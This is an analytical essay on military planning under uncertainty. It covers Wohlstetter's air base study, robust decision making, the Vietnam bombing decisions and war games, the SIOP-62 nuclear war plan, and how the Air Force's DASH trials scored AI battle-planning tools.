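In an attack with 30 bombs, the close overseas bases ranked second, well ahead of refuelling in the air, but they lost that lead when the attack grew to 120 bombs. The Air Force would then have needed 1,500 spare B-47s to replace those destroyed on the ground at these bases, up from 580 in the smaller attack. The system that refuelled on the ground would have needed only 395, up from 40.

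A compromise between two plans can combine their weaknesses. The bases in Labrador and Newfoundland were such a compromise, and they did worst. They were far enough from the targets to need a great many tankers, and too far outside the American radar network for the bombers to get away in time.

The last column is less reliable than the others. Its figures for the close overseas bases are based on the assumption that the Soviets strike twice for every American strike, which accounts for some of the increase in cost. The first two columns don't depend on this assumption.

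Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and refuelling them on the ground overseas, where they would spend only two or three hours at bases near the enemy. The Air Force would have many more of these bases than it needed for traffic, choose among them partly at random, and use feints and dummy bombers to waste Soviet bombs. The plan applied the idea behind mixed strategies, though the team did not solve a formal game to find the odds.

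With the defences planned for 1956, a single Soviet strike with 120 bombs could also destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers on their American bases. Adequate warning would reduce the loss to below 20 per cent. The team wanted more radar, faster evacuation, and an alarm that went off automatically when too many unidentified aircraft appeared on the radar. They suggested making the alarm sensitive enough to send the bombers away two or three times a year, as practice.

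These measures all aimed to have the bombers somewhere else when the bombs fell, which would help whether the Soviets had 30 bombs or 240. Spreading the bombers over more permanent bases would help only until the Soviets built more bombs.

The team also gave three of the systems $40 billion each and designed them for the enemy described in intelligence estimates. They then calculated how many targets each would destroy if those estimates were wrong.

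| System | Enemy as expected | Enemy stronger | Enemy weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bases, refuelling on the ground overseas | 501 | 265 | 1,291 |
| Overseas bases close to the enemy | 165 | 67 | 606 |
| US bases, refuelling in the air | 88 | 13 | about 390 |

Of these systems, refuelling on the ground is best in every future considered, so, unlike with X and Y, planners don't have to estimate the probability of each future or choose between expected score and regret.

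The obvious danger for the recommended system was losing the overseas bases, perhaps because allies withdrew permission to use them. If the Air Force lost the bases within about 2,000 miles of the Soviet Union, the system would still destroy 478 targets. If it lost every overseas base, it could turn some bombers into tankers, send the rest on one-way missions and destroy 206. The system that refuelled in the air didn't need overseas bases, but so much of its budget went on tankers that it destroyed only 88 targets, fewer than the recommended system would destroy even without any overseas bases.

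All these numbers come from calculations about a war that never took place. The team also did most of its detailed work on a single set of targets, Soviet industry, and acknowledged that overseas bases had an advantage against enemy supply lines, where the targets change quickly. Still, in the first table the second-best system costs over 50 per cent more than the recommended one at every level of attack, so small errors in the estimates would not have changed which system was cheapest.

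### What the Air Force adopted

The Air Force was already moving towards the recommended system when the study came out. It planned to refuel some groups of medium bombers on the ground overseas and had similar plans for heavy bombers. It is hard to say how much RAND influenced these plans. The team had issued an earlier version of the study in March 1953 and presented its results to the Air Force. But the study attributes the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile of nuclear weapons, which could have concerned officers even without RAND's work.

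Wohlstetter later wrote that the Air Force had adopted some elements of the system "in principle". But it didn't give up overseas bases. From 1957, it kept some B-47s on alert there under a program called Reflex, although the study had suggested keeping bombers on alert in the United States instead.

The study may have had more influence on how people thought about nuclear war. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) credits Wohlstetter and his circle with the distinction between a force that can strike first and one that can strike back after an attack, and with the idea of putting missiles in hardened underground silos. The book collects the Wohlstetters' work with commentaries by colleagues and former students, so it is likely to be generous to them, but the distinction did become standard.

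### Opposed-systems design

In 1968, Wohlstetter named this kind of work opposed-systems design. It means designing forces and policies for aims that other governments are likely to oppose, and studying the aims along with the means. The analyst treats the official objective as provisional because the work may show that the objective conflicts with another or costs too much.

A good design should also include an estimate of when it will stop working, so that a government knows when to start on the replacement. The air base team did this when it estimated for how many years warning of an attack would remain enough. The first sketch of the next study, on defending the bombers after 1960, had a section called "After After 1960". Wohlstetter thought smaller nuclear powers were neglecting this and building forces about ten years late, which could meet only the previous decade's threat.

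Such a date is easier to set for some plans than for others. Wohlstetter thought the method worked best where technology decided the result, as with missiles aimed at an airfield. He knew of no convincing analysis of this kind for a whole war between large armies, where terrain, morale and training matter more. In Ukraine, a change in jamming could make guided shells ineffective within weeks or months, so the right date would have been hard to set in advance.

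Wohlstetter settled doubtful assumptions in favour of the plan he expected to lose. The air base study, for example, included no cost for bombers lost during repeated aerial refuelling. If a plan still loses badly under such favourable assumptions, more accurate figures on those points would only make it look worse. The team didn't always do this, as the assumption of two Soviet strikes for every American one shows.

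In the 1958 lecture, Wohlstetter also separated disasters that an enemy chooses from those that are bad luck. Planners should assume that an attacking enemy will look for the weakest point. They can use rough probabilities for storms, because an airfield's importance doesn't make a storm more likely to close it. He thought political losses were more like storms than attacks. The United States, for instance, was fairly likely to lose a few overseas bases within ten years but very unlikely to lose them all.

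This distinction helps with a problem in worst-case planning, which is that someone can always think of a worse case. Wohlstetter joked that Maine might defect and take its air base with it. A planner who took every such possibility equally seriously would find no acceptable place to base the bombers.

### Robust decision making

Wohlstetter's team tried its alternatives against a limited number of futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, described a way of doing this with far more of them in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The approach, now called robust decision making, usually goes like this:

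1. Analysts and decision-makers list their goals, the available actions and the things they are uncertain about, and build a model that connects them.
2. They take a proposed plan and run it through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors.
3. A search program looks for a simple description of the futures in which the plan fails.
4. They revise the plan to do better in those futures, and run it again.
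5. The decision-makers compare what the revised plans gain and lose, and choose one.

In work for a water agency in Southern California, Lempert and colleagues found that the agency's plan did badly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced the water the agency could import, and less rain soaked into the ground. This finding is much more useful to a manager than an average over all the futures, because the agency can watch for those conditions and prepare for them.

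Analysts don't have to agree on how likely each future is before they start. They can first find the futures in which the plan fails, then work out how likely those futures would have to be to justify changing it, as with the 4/7 threshold for X and Y.

Many of the revised plans include signposts, which are events that would show that an important assumption is failing, and change course if one appears. Suppose the staff choosing between X and Y can start with X and switch to Y if a signpost shows that Future 2 or 3 is coming. Keeping both options open lowers the score by one point in every future, so the new plan scores 9, 5 and 4. Its expected score is 8.1, nearly as high as X's 8.3, and its maximum regret is only 1.

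The calculation assumes that the signpost always works and that the staff sees it in time. If the enemy can hide it, the staff will stay with X in the bad futures and score 9, 1 and 0. The expected score is then 7.3 and the maximum regret is 5, both worse than for plain X. A good signpost against an enemy is therefore one that is hard to hide or fake, such as the construction of a new railway, rather than radio traffic.

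In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016), Lempert and colleagues applied the method to the mix of air-delivered munitions the United States should stock. The problem suits the method well because a stockpile takes years to build, and the best mix depends on which wars the country fights and what targets it has to hit. If planners optimize for one official scenario and a different war happens, they can end up with the wrong weapons. The study was a demonstration, so it is evidence that defence planners can use the method, but not that the resulting stockpile would do better in a war.

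### What robustness costs

Y scores three points less than X in the future that the staff considers most likely. If the staff makes many similar decisions and its probabilities are right, it will do worse on average by always choosing Y. Kahn and Mann's compromise air defence also did slightly worse against each size of attack than a defence designed for that size. Such a compromise can be a good choice when one disaster would end the war, but it is a poor one when the staff can recover from a loss and try again.

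The air base study may make robustness look cheaper than it usually is, because its recommended system was best in nearly every future the team tried. Wohlstetter thought such systems were more often the result of design than of luck. He also thought a little extra strength could make the analysis easier. For example, it was hard to calculate whether bombing would cut off a surviving stretch of runway from its taxiways, but adding a few more taxiways cost very little and made the question unimportant. Extra bombers or ammunition are much more expensive, so planners can't deal with every uncertainty this way.

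Someone also has to choose the futures, so the share of them in which a plan fails isn't the plan's probability of failure. If a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, an analyst could halve the failure rate from 20 to 10 per cent by adding 1,000 futures in which the plan works. Robust decision making reduces this problem by searching for the conditions under which a plan fails instead of just counting failures, but it can't find a condition that nobody put in the model.

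The most serious objection to such plans in a war is that the enemy can look for the futures in which they fail. Suppose a plan fails in only 1 per cent of the futures tested. If the weather determines which future happens, and the test matches the real odds, the staff can probably accept that risk. If the enemy chooses the future and knows where the plan fails, it may fail every time. The Go program KataGo won almost all its ordinary games, but it still lost to a program trained to find its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones.

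Planners should probably combine two approaches, as Wohlstetter suggested. They can sample widely over weather, harvests, the decisions of neutral countries and similar factors. For anything the enemy controls, they should search for the worst result the enemy could bring about, then see whether they have the means to prevent it. A description of where a plan fails would be especially useful to an enemy, so it needs at least as much protection as the plan.

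### Testing more futures with AI

Much of the difficulty of testing many futures came from limited computing power. If a detailed simulation takes a minute per case, one computer needs almost two years to run the million or so cases that worried Hitch, but a thousand computers can finish in under 18 hours. An AI advisor can set up the runs, describe the failures in plain language and suggest a factor that the staff forgot. It could then play the enemy and search for a gap in the plan, which is a harder test than drawing futures at random.

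But a million runs of one model aren't a million independent tests. If the model wrongly assumes that the enemy will stand and fight, every run will contain that mistake, and a plan can look robust just because of it. It would help to use several models built on different assumptions, as Davis and Blumenthal wanted the Pentagon to do in 1991. Language models make this easier, but those trained on similar text may also share assumptions.

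Recent evidence on how well language models plan for many possible futures is mixed and indirect. In 2026, Denzel's planners in Japan got useful results by producing several drafts and studying where each failed, which is close to the third step of robust decision making. But the models in WARBENCH tended to plan for one version of events when gaps and conflicts in the reports should have led them to prepare for several.

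Neither source compares plans tested across many futures with untested plans, so neither can show how much the testing helps. The WARBENCH models were also asked for a plan. A staff that asks the same model for the ten most likely ways a plan could fail, and for the date or event that should end it, may get a better answer.

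## How much past leaders trusted optimized plans

A list of the ways a plan could fail helps only if the people in charge use it. In 1964 American officials played two war games in which limited bombing of North Vietnam led to a long ground war. The United States began bombing the North the next year anyway, and by 1968 it had about half a million troops in the South.

A common explanation is that American leaders trusted calculations too much. People who say this may be making any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

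| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Leaders believed a calculation and acted on it | The calculation came first, leaders relied on it in private, and they changed course when the figures changed |
| Leaders used a calculation to justify a choice they had already made | The choice came first, and their private reasons differed from their public ones |
| Leaders ignored analysis that warned them | The warning reached them before they decided, and they neither followed nor answered it |

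Better calculations would help in the first case but make little difference in the other two. More than one claim can be true of the same decision, because a leader may trust one study and ignore another.

### The choice of graduated pressure

By mid-1964 the Viet Cong were routinely beating South Vietnamese army units. In November a government working group set out three options for President Johnson, according to *Chairmen in Crisis* (Poole and Andrade, 2013), an official history for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

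| Option | What it involved | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Continue the present policy | General Westmoreland, for the time being |
| B | Bomb the North heavily and without pauses until Hanoi gave in | The Joint Chiefs |
| C | Bomb a little harder at each step while offering talks | Robert McNamara, who wanted a "determined" version, and the Pacific commander |

In December Johnson approved a slow start, with Option C to follow if the South Vietnamese government grew stronger. The main bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965.

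The theory behind Option C was called graduated pressure. General Maxwell Taylor, who chaired the Joint Chiefs until July 1964, wanted to change Hanoi's mind by showing that the United States could destroy what North Vietnam had built, without destroying most of it. The targets still standing mattered most, because they were what Hanoi had left to lose. The theory could work only if Hanoi would give up at some level of damage and the United States was willing to inflict that much. In Poole and Andrade's account of nine months of argument over the bombing, no one tries to estimate that level.

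The recorded reasons are mostly political. Johnson worried that China would enter the war, that the government in Saigon would collapse, and that Congress and the public wouldn't support a larger war. He said it would be wrong to enter a sick patient in a ten-round fight. General Earle Wheeler, Taylor's successor, argued for Option B by comparing the situation to a poker game. The closest thing to a calculation was a list of 94 targets. No calculation recommended Option C, so the first claim doesn't fit this decision very well.

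Taylor reasonably argued for starting slowly because the United States could move from C to B at any time but couldn't move back. The same reasoning favours plans with signposts, and in both cases it is weak when the enemy can use the delay. Taylor conceded that C was "no good" if it took six months. The Americans didn't attack North Vietnam's major oil refineries until June 1966, fifteen months after the campaign began.

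Some of the officials who chose graduated pressure had doubts about it. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense who recommended Option C, wrote that it stood "some chance of coming out very badly", according to a Hoover Institution essay. The essay argues that McNamara also had doubts but talked himself out of them because Johnson wanted a policy between war and withdrawal.

### The Sigma war games

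The Pentagon ran the first of the two games, Sigma I-64, from April 6 to 9, 1964. Three teams of about 15 people each came from the military, the intelligence agencies and other parts of the government. They played two moves, and umpires decided the results by judgment rather than fixed rules, according to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members* (1964). Kempster (1985) reported in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* that the second game took place in late summer, a few months before the sustained bombing.

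In the war game, experts on Southeast Asia played the North Vietnamese government. When the Americans bombed lightly to show their resolve, the experts sent large numbers of soldiers into the Central Highlands of South Vietnam, and the United States had to send troops to fight them. The Hoover essay says the game ended after five years of fighting, with 500,000 American troops in South Vietnam and little hope of success. William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state who later led the working group on the three options, found this "too harsh".

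According to War on the Rocks, the director of the Sigma I-64 war game wrote in 1964 that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment South Vietnam could deliver by air and commando raids. The report on the game also warned that the policy would need strong support from Congress and the public.

The third claim fits these games fairly well. Bundy's brother McGeorge, Johnson's national security adviser, took part in the Sigma series, as did Wheeler and the Air Force chief, Curtis LeMay. But the organizers of a Hoover Institution panel on the series found little evidence that the games influenced policy. Calling a result too harsh doesn't explain what the United States would do if Hanoi made the move the experts had made on its behalf.

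But the warning was weaker than it looks today. The players in Hanoi's role weren't actually being bombed, so they may have been bolder than a real government. Some of the players were also helping to plan American policy, which makes it less impressive that the games, according to the Hoover Institution, correctly predicted when the United States would start bombing and land Marines at Da Nang. The prediction about Hanoi is harder to dismiss, but Poole and Andrade write that Hanoi had started sending regular troops south by mid-1964, so the games may have been right about what would happen but wrong that bombing would cause it. Supporters of Option B could also take the failure of light bombing as a reason to bomb harder.

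### What McNamara believed

McNamara said after his first visit to South Vietnam in 1962 that "every quantitative measurement" showed the United States was winning, which is probably the best evidence for the first claim. But in December 1963 he told Johnson that the situation in the countryside had been getting worse for months, and that Washington had missed this because it relied on distorted South Vietnamese reports. So he had already lost faith in those figures before the main decisions to escalate.

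On November 30, 1965, McNamara recommended sending many more troops to Vietnam. In the same memo, he gave about even odds that the war would be at a stalemate in early 1967, with a higher level of fighting. He clearly didn't think a calculation had guaranteed victory, though people may reasonably object to sending soldiers to war on those odds.

Officials kept getting discouraging studies of the bombing. The New York Times reported in its account of the Pentagon Papers that the campaign began even though the intelligence agencies had judged that it wouldn't make Hanoi stop supporting the Viet Cong. In August 1966 the Jasons, the scientists who proposed the sensor barrier in Laos, concluded that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war. The CIA estimated that the United States spent $6.60 for each dollar of damage it did in 1965 and $9.60 in 1966.

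The CIA's ratio is a poor criterion by itself, since a rich country might accept it if the damage won the war. But together with the Jasons' finding, it suggested that the campaign was getting more expensive without achieving its purpose. McNamara grew more sceptical, and on November 1, 1967, he proposed stopping the bombing. Johnson rejected the proposal, and McNamara left the Pentagon in February 1968. Johnson did not stop all bombing of the North until that November.

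Robert McNamara, the official best known for trusting numbers, slowly changed his mind about bombing North Vietnam as the numbers got worse. President Johnson had many of the same studies but continued the bombing.

McNamara wrote in his 1995 memoir, *In Retrospect*, that "we were wrong, terribly wrong". He regretted not forcing a debate about the "loose assumptions, unasked questions, and thin analyses" behind the military strategy in Vietnam. He was famous for analysis, so he may have preferred to blame a lack of it. His memos from 1965 and 1967 show that he already had doubts then, although he was much more hopeful in public.

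### Did systems analysis lose the war?

Critics blame the way McNamara's staff thought. According to the Hoover essay, McNamara and his assistants viewed human relations through economics and systems analysis, so they expected Hanoi to weigh costs and benefits as they would. The essay quotes Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1964 that planners should assume the enemy "is in much the same position as we". It also cites the sensors in Laos and the habit of measuring everything, most famously the body count.

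The critics are right that American officials badly underestimated what Hanoi would endure. It is less clear that systems analysis led them to this mistake. Schelling's work was about bargaining and didn't provide a way to calculate how much bombing Hanoi could take. *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (Acquisition Talk, 2019) quotes a textbook that describes systems analysis as mostly exploring what follows from different assumptions, and says that it "ordinarily is not concerned with computing an optimum solution." An analyst who worked this way in 1964 would have asked what to do if Hanoi didn't give in.

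LeMay's views also count against the critics' explanation. He strongly disliked McNamara's methods, but he too expected bombing to make Hanoi stop supporting the Viet Cong, and he wanted much more bombing. If people with such different training made a similar assumption, the training probably doesn't explain it.

In their 1971 book, Enthoven and Smith replied to the critics that the Systems Analysis office had no role in Vietnam before mid-1965 and never had a leading role in strategy. They wrote that the real problem was too little analysis. They had run the office, so they had an obvious reason to say this. But the office doesn't appear in Poole and Andrade's account of the 1964 debate, and the strategy of attrition came from Westmoreland. In 1967 the office argued against sending him more troops because the enemy largely controlled its own losses.

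This clears the office of most of the blame, but not McNamara, who had more influence over the war than any of his analysts. The Hoover essay also offers a simpler explanation, that graduated pressure let Johnson put off choosing between a large war and withdrawal. This explanation is close to the second claim, except that it involves a theory rather than a calculation.

In a joke from the Vietnam War, officials feed a Pentagon computer everything they can count about the two countries, such as population, factories and tanks, and ask when the United States will win. The computer answers that the United States won in 1964. Colonel Harry Summers, who retold the joke in a 1982 book, called it a bitter story that went around near the end of the war.

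RAND's *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* (1968) opens with the worry that the worst disaster of Vietnam might be the lessons people drew from it. Deciding to do less analysis, if that were the lesson, would not have helped a government that already had the Sigma games and the Jasons' study and didn't act on them.

### The first nuclear war plan

Calculation affected American plans for nuclear war much more directly. Until 1960 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, and the commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific each planned their own attacks, often on the same targets. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had a joint staff write a single plan under General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command. The result was SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962.

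*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing for President Kennedy, describes the plan as the "optimum employment" of American nuclear forces. The planners cut more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations, which they covered with 1,060 aim points. With enough warning, the United States would have launched 3,267 weapons, or about three for each aim point.

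Rules about assurance explain much of this number. If each weapon has a probability *p* of reaching its target and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* weapons arrives is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses an invented value of 50 per cent for *p*.

| Weapons per aim point | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 93.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% |

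An assurance of 75 per cent takes two weapons per aim point, 85 per cent takes three, and 95 per cent takes five. Going from 75 to 95 per cent would add 3,000 weapons for a thousand aim points.

President Eisenhower approved a minimum of 75 per cent in February 1960. The average in the finished plan was 85 per cent, according to the Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). The planners used 95 per cent for targets that directly threatened the United States, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). So a president could set the minimum and still have little control over the size of the attack.

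The rules about damage raised the number further. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who headed the Navy, complained that buildings in Hiroshima that the bomb left useless and nobody ever repaired wouldn't have counted as sufficiently damaged. The planners assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a Soviet city the size of Nagasaki, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004). The bomb that devastated Nagasaki was about 22 kilotons.

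The planners also counted only damage from blast, because they considered fire too unpredictable to include. Fire doubles the damage from modern nuclear weapons, by what the historian Lynn Eden considers a very conservative estimate (Burr 2004, *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*). Leaving it out increased the danger to civilians, since it led to more weapons and an underestimate of how many people each would kill. The omission may have seemed cautious because it avoided overstating what each weapon would do to a target.

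In 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, roughly half the population, and 104 million in China. They expected even a first strike to severely damage only 42 per cent of the Soviet forces that could attack the United States. A high chance of hitting each target therefore didn't give the United States a high chance of escaping retaliation.

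### Who objected and what changed

Several senior officials objected before the plan took effect. Gates's office told Power that counting only blast might make the plan call for too many weapons. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, visited Power's headquarters in November 1960 and reported "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". Eisenhower told an aide that the briefing had "frightened the devil out of me". The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan would hit communist countries even if they had not joined the war, according to the National Security Archive.

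The leaders approved the plan anyway. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir that RAND published in 2008, Glenn Kent describes how the Air Force won their approval. The services disagreed about how many bombers would get through, how much bad weather would hamper carrier aircraft and how hard the targets were to destroy. Kent, then an Air Force colonel, proposed defining the plan as only a list of which weapons went to which aim points. Power asked the Army and Navy for changes to the list, accepted all of them, and told Gates that nobody disputed the plan. Gates gave the Joint Chiefs one night to consider it, and they approved it the next morning.

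This was clever, and Kent has a good argument that one plan was better than several that might interfere with each other. But the most important questions were whether the attack would work and whether it was far too large, and his definition excluded both from discussion.

Eisenhower's fear suggests that he did not simply trust the numbers, but he had only weeks left in office and no other plan. Kennedy's choices were also narrow. SIOP-62 had 14 options, but they differed mainly in how many hours the forces had to prepare. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that leaving out part of it would carry grave risks. They were partly right, because each wave of bombers depended on earlier ones to destroy the air defences. Fitting the parts together so closely made the full attack more efficient, but it also made a smaller attack harder to order.

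McNamara was appalled by the plan and demanded more choice. The next version, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962. It had five main options, some of which avoided cities at first, and kept some weapons in reserve. In *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, Burr (2007) reports that the planners still required a 90 per cent expectation of severe damage to nuclear sites and assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. Power had seen no need to change the old rules. Presidents did not get the more limited options they wanted until the late 1970s and early 1980s.

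### How calculation gained authority

The secrecy of SIOP-62 made its numbers hard to challenge. In August 1961 the Navy sent Power's staff the results of its own war game of the plan. Power complained that civilian organizations had seen secret information, stopped all of his staff's games in which people played the two sides, and had the material destroyed. The Navy was confident that nothing had leaked. The Joint Chiefs then barred civilian contractors from games of current war plans. Power may have been sincerely worried about secrets, but these restrictions left fewer people able to test the plan.

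Precise percentages also hid how much the planners were guessing. With three weapons per aim point, assurance is 87.5 per cent if each weapon has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, but 78 per cent if that chance is 40 per cent and 94 per cent if it is 60. Because nobody had flown bombers through Soviet air defences in a nuclear war, and the services disagreed about how many would get through, an honest estimate would have been a wide range.

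The planners also lacked good data on some of what they left out, such as fire damage. Before a nuclear test in 1953, engineers made a house highly fire-resistant to measure the effects of blast on it. Tests like this gave planners good figures for blast but poor ones for fire, and the poor figures then seemed like a reason to leave fire out. In the 1980s, the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues developed a way to predict fire damage. The admiral who was second in command of the planning staff cancelled further research in the early 1990s, on the grounds that fire was just "gravy".

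People also cared about the numbers because budgets depended on them. Under McNamara, a service that wanted a new weapon had to defend it in terms that his analysts accepted. An article from those years in Air & Space Forces Magazine complains that the Air Force had pioneered these methods when soldiers still controlled them. Soldiers could also use calculations to get money. Admiral Roy Johnson, the deputy head of Power's planning staff, later said that overkill "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget". He wasn't a neutral witness, because he was a Navy officer and the Navy competed with the Air Force for that budget.

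In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, Schlesinger (1967) thought Congress had wasted far too much attention on whether cost-effectiveness analysis was a good idea in the abstract, and he wanted to know how it worked in a highly political setting. SIOP-62 shows why this matters, because Kistiakowsky's objections were mostly correct but came too late to change the plan.

Analysts can fool themselves even without political pressure. Kahn and Mann used the word "modelism" for being more interested in the model than in the real world. Quade gave a similar warning in RAND's 1968 textbook on systems analysis, and added that analysts tend not to question their organization's cherished beliefs. An analyst who has spent a year on a model knows its details better than any critic, and can easily mistake this for knowledge of the war. The people who receive the results can make the same mistake,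 and are less likely to notice it.

### Decisions that analysis improved

Analysis has had successes as well as disasters. In the Second World War, British analysts worked out that larger convoys would be safer. Escorts have to guard the edge of a convoy, and its length grows with the square root of the number of ships, so doubling the ships makes the edge only about 41 per cent longer. The same escorts can therefore protect more ships. A U-boat that gets through can sink only a few ships whatever the convoy's size, so a larger convoy loses a smaller share. The Admiralty had preferred smaller convoys but changed its policy in 1943.

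In the early 1960s, NATO officials thought that 175 Soviet divisions made a non-nuclear defence of Western Europe hopeless. Enthoven's analysts noticed that the Soviet army had about twice as many soldiers as the American army but more than ten times as many divisions, so many of those divisions had to be small, badly equipped or short of men. This gave Western governments a reason to consider defending Europe without using nuclear weapons at once, though it didn't prove that NATO would win.

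Kent later led a study of every way to limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack, including missiles, air defences, warning systems and fallout shelters. He found that whatever the United States spent on these measures, the Soviet Union could overcome them by spending less on a larger attack. If $2 billion of defences would save ten million people, for example, and the Soviets could put those people at risk again with $1 billion of missiles, the United States would fall further behind with each round of spending. According to his colleagues at RAND, the study led the government to put less emphasis on limiting damage and more on forces that could survive an attack and strike back, and it helped lay the groundwork for arms control. They admired Kent and may overstate his influence, but his argument is strong because it accounts for how the enemy would respond.

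Most of these success stories come from the analysts themselves, and the air base study owes a good deal of its reputation to Wohlstetter's friends. Successes can also be overlooked, because a study that stops a bad weapon or attack leaves nothing for historians to argue about, while people remember failures such as Vietnam. Nobody has a complete list of military studies and their results, so the cases here can't show how often analysis helped.

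## What tests of AI planners have measured

Researchers can test AI planners by giving the same problem to software and to officers and comparing the results, whereas nobody can rerun the bombing of North Vietnam with a different plan to see whether better analysis would have helped. In some of these tests, the software did much better than the officers. How much we can learn about war from these results depends on what the testers scored and whether an opponent could respond to the plans.

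### The Air Force's DASH trials

The best-known results come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of three trials the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025. In each trial, programmers from several companies and the Air Force had about two weeks to build AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets during a fight.

DASH 1 tested tools for working out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. American and Canadian staff played one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. With the tools, they made decisions seven times faster and found three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The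 Air Force said the tools made about as many errors as people. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the staff had already played one scenario without the tools. It would have been easier to separate the two effects if half the staff had started with the tools.

The task in DASH 2 was to choose a weapon for each target. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The department rated the software as accurate as people. It added that in one case, adjusting a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

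Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the trials, was less enthusiastic. He told reporters that the AI produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the AI's plans weren't fully viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* both include his example, a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

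Both accounts can be right, because people also make mistakes. But mistakes are harder to catch in a list of 300 plans than in one of three. If 70 per cent of the plans are valid, 90 of the 300 are not. An officer who takes one minute to check each plan needs five hours for each problem, and 100 hours for everything one company's tool produced in an hour. A staff would check only the plans at the top of the list, where the optimizer's curse makes overestimated plans more common.

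In DASH 3, held in September 2025, seven teams built tools to write whole courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled Navy ship. The Air Force compared the tools with American, Canadian and British personnel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that, by the Air Force's own scoring, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans. The tools took less than a minute and the people about 19 minutes.

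This comparison favoured the software in several ways. It compared the best of several tools with typical human performance, although the best human team might also have scored well above 48 per cent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, listed other advantages in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company with the winning tool had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts for its software. The people had to remember the material under deliberate time pressure. Many of the problems were outside their training, and one participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare.

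Some of these disadvantages are realistic. Officers in a war face unfamiliar problems under pressure, and software's ability to reliably store facts such as a missile's range is a real strength. A headquarters could also prepare data about its own weapons months in advance, but it would have much less time to tidy up reports that arrive during a battle.

### What "viable" meant

A "viable" plan can mean one that one's own side could carry out or one that would defeat an enemy. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, explain that the Air Force essentially used the term to mean that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. Ohlund similarly lists risk, fuel, time, routes and which aircraft to send together as factors the tools considered. The briefing documents also gave the chance that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target, so the scoring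 may have partly accounted for whether weapons would work. But the Air Force's account mentions no opponent who could move the target, set a trap or otherwise respond to the plan.

The 97 per cent is therefore mostly a measure of feasibility, which is still worth having because an aircraft that runs out of fuel fails whatever the enemy does. Let *f* be the share of plans that are feasible and *w* the chance that a feasible plan succeeds against the enemy. If a commander picks a plan at random and doesn't check it:

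chance of success = f × w

With *f* at 0.97 for the best tool and 0.48 for people, the tool's plans are more likely to succeed overall unless feasible human plans succeed at least twice as often as the tool's feasible plans. For example, if *w* were 30 per cent for the tool and 60 per cent for people, both would succeed about 29 per cent of the time. But if the staff throws out every infeasible plan, only *w* matters, and DASH 3 didn't measure it.

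The trial also can't show whether the tools had stopped making mistakes about clouds, because the simulation couldn't fully include weather. The organizers introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs) during DASH 3, but he said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force counts writing courses of action as one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

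The Air Force has continued the trials in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that after a trial in May, Ohlund said early data showed much faster decisions. His team was still analysing the data in July. In a later trial, a Space Force member led a crew that worked with Air Force battle managers. Officials emphasized how well the two services worked together and how the tools could reduce mental workload (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). Speed and workload matter to a commander, but neither shows whether a plan would succeed.

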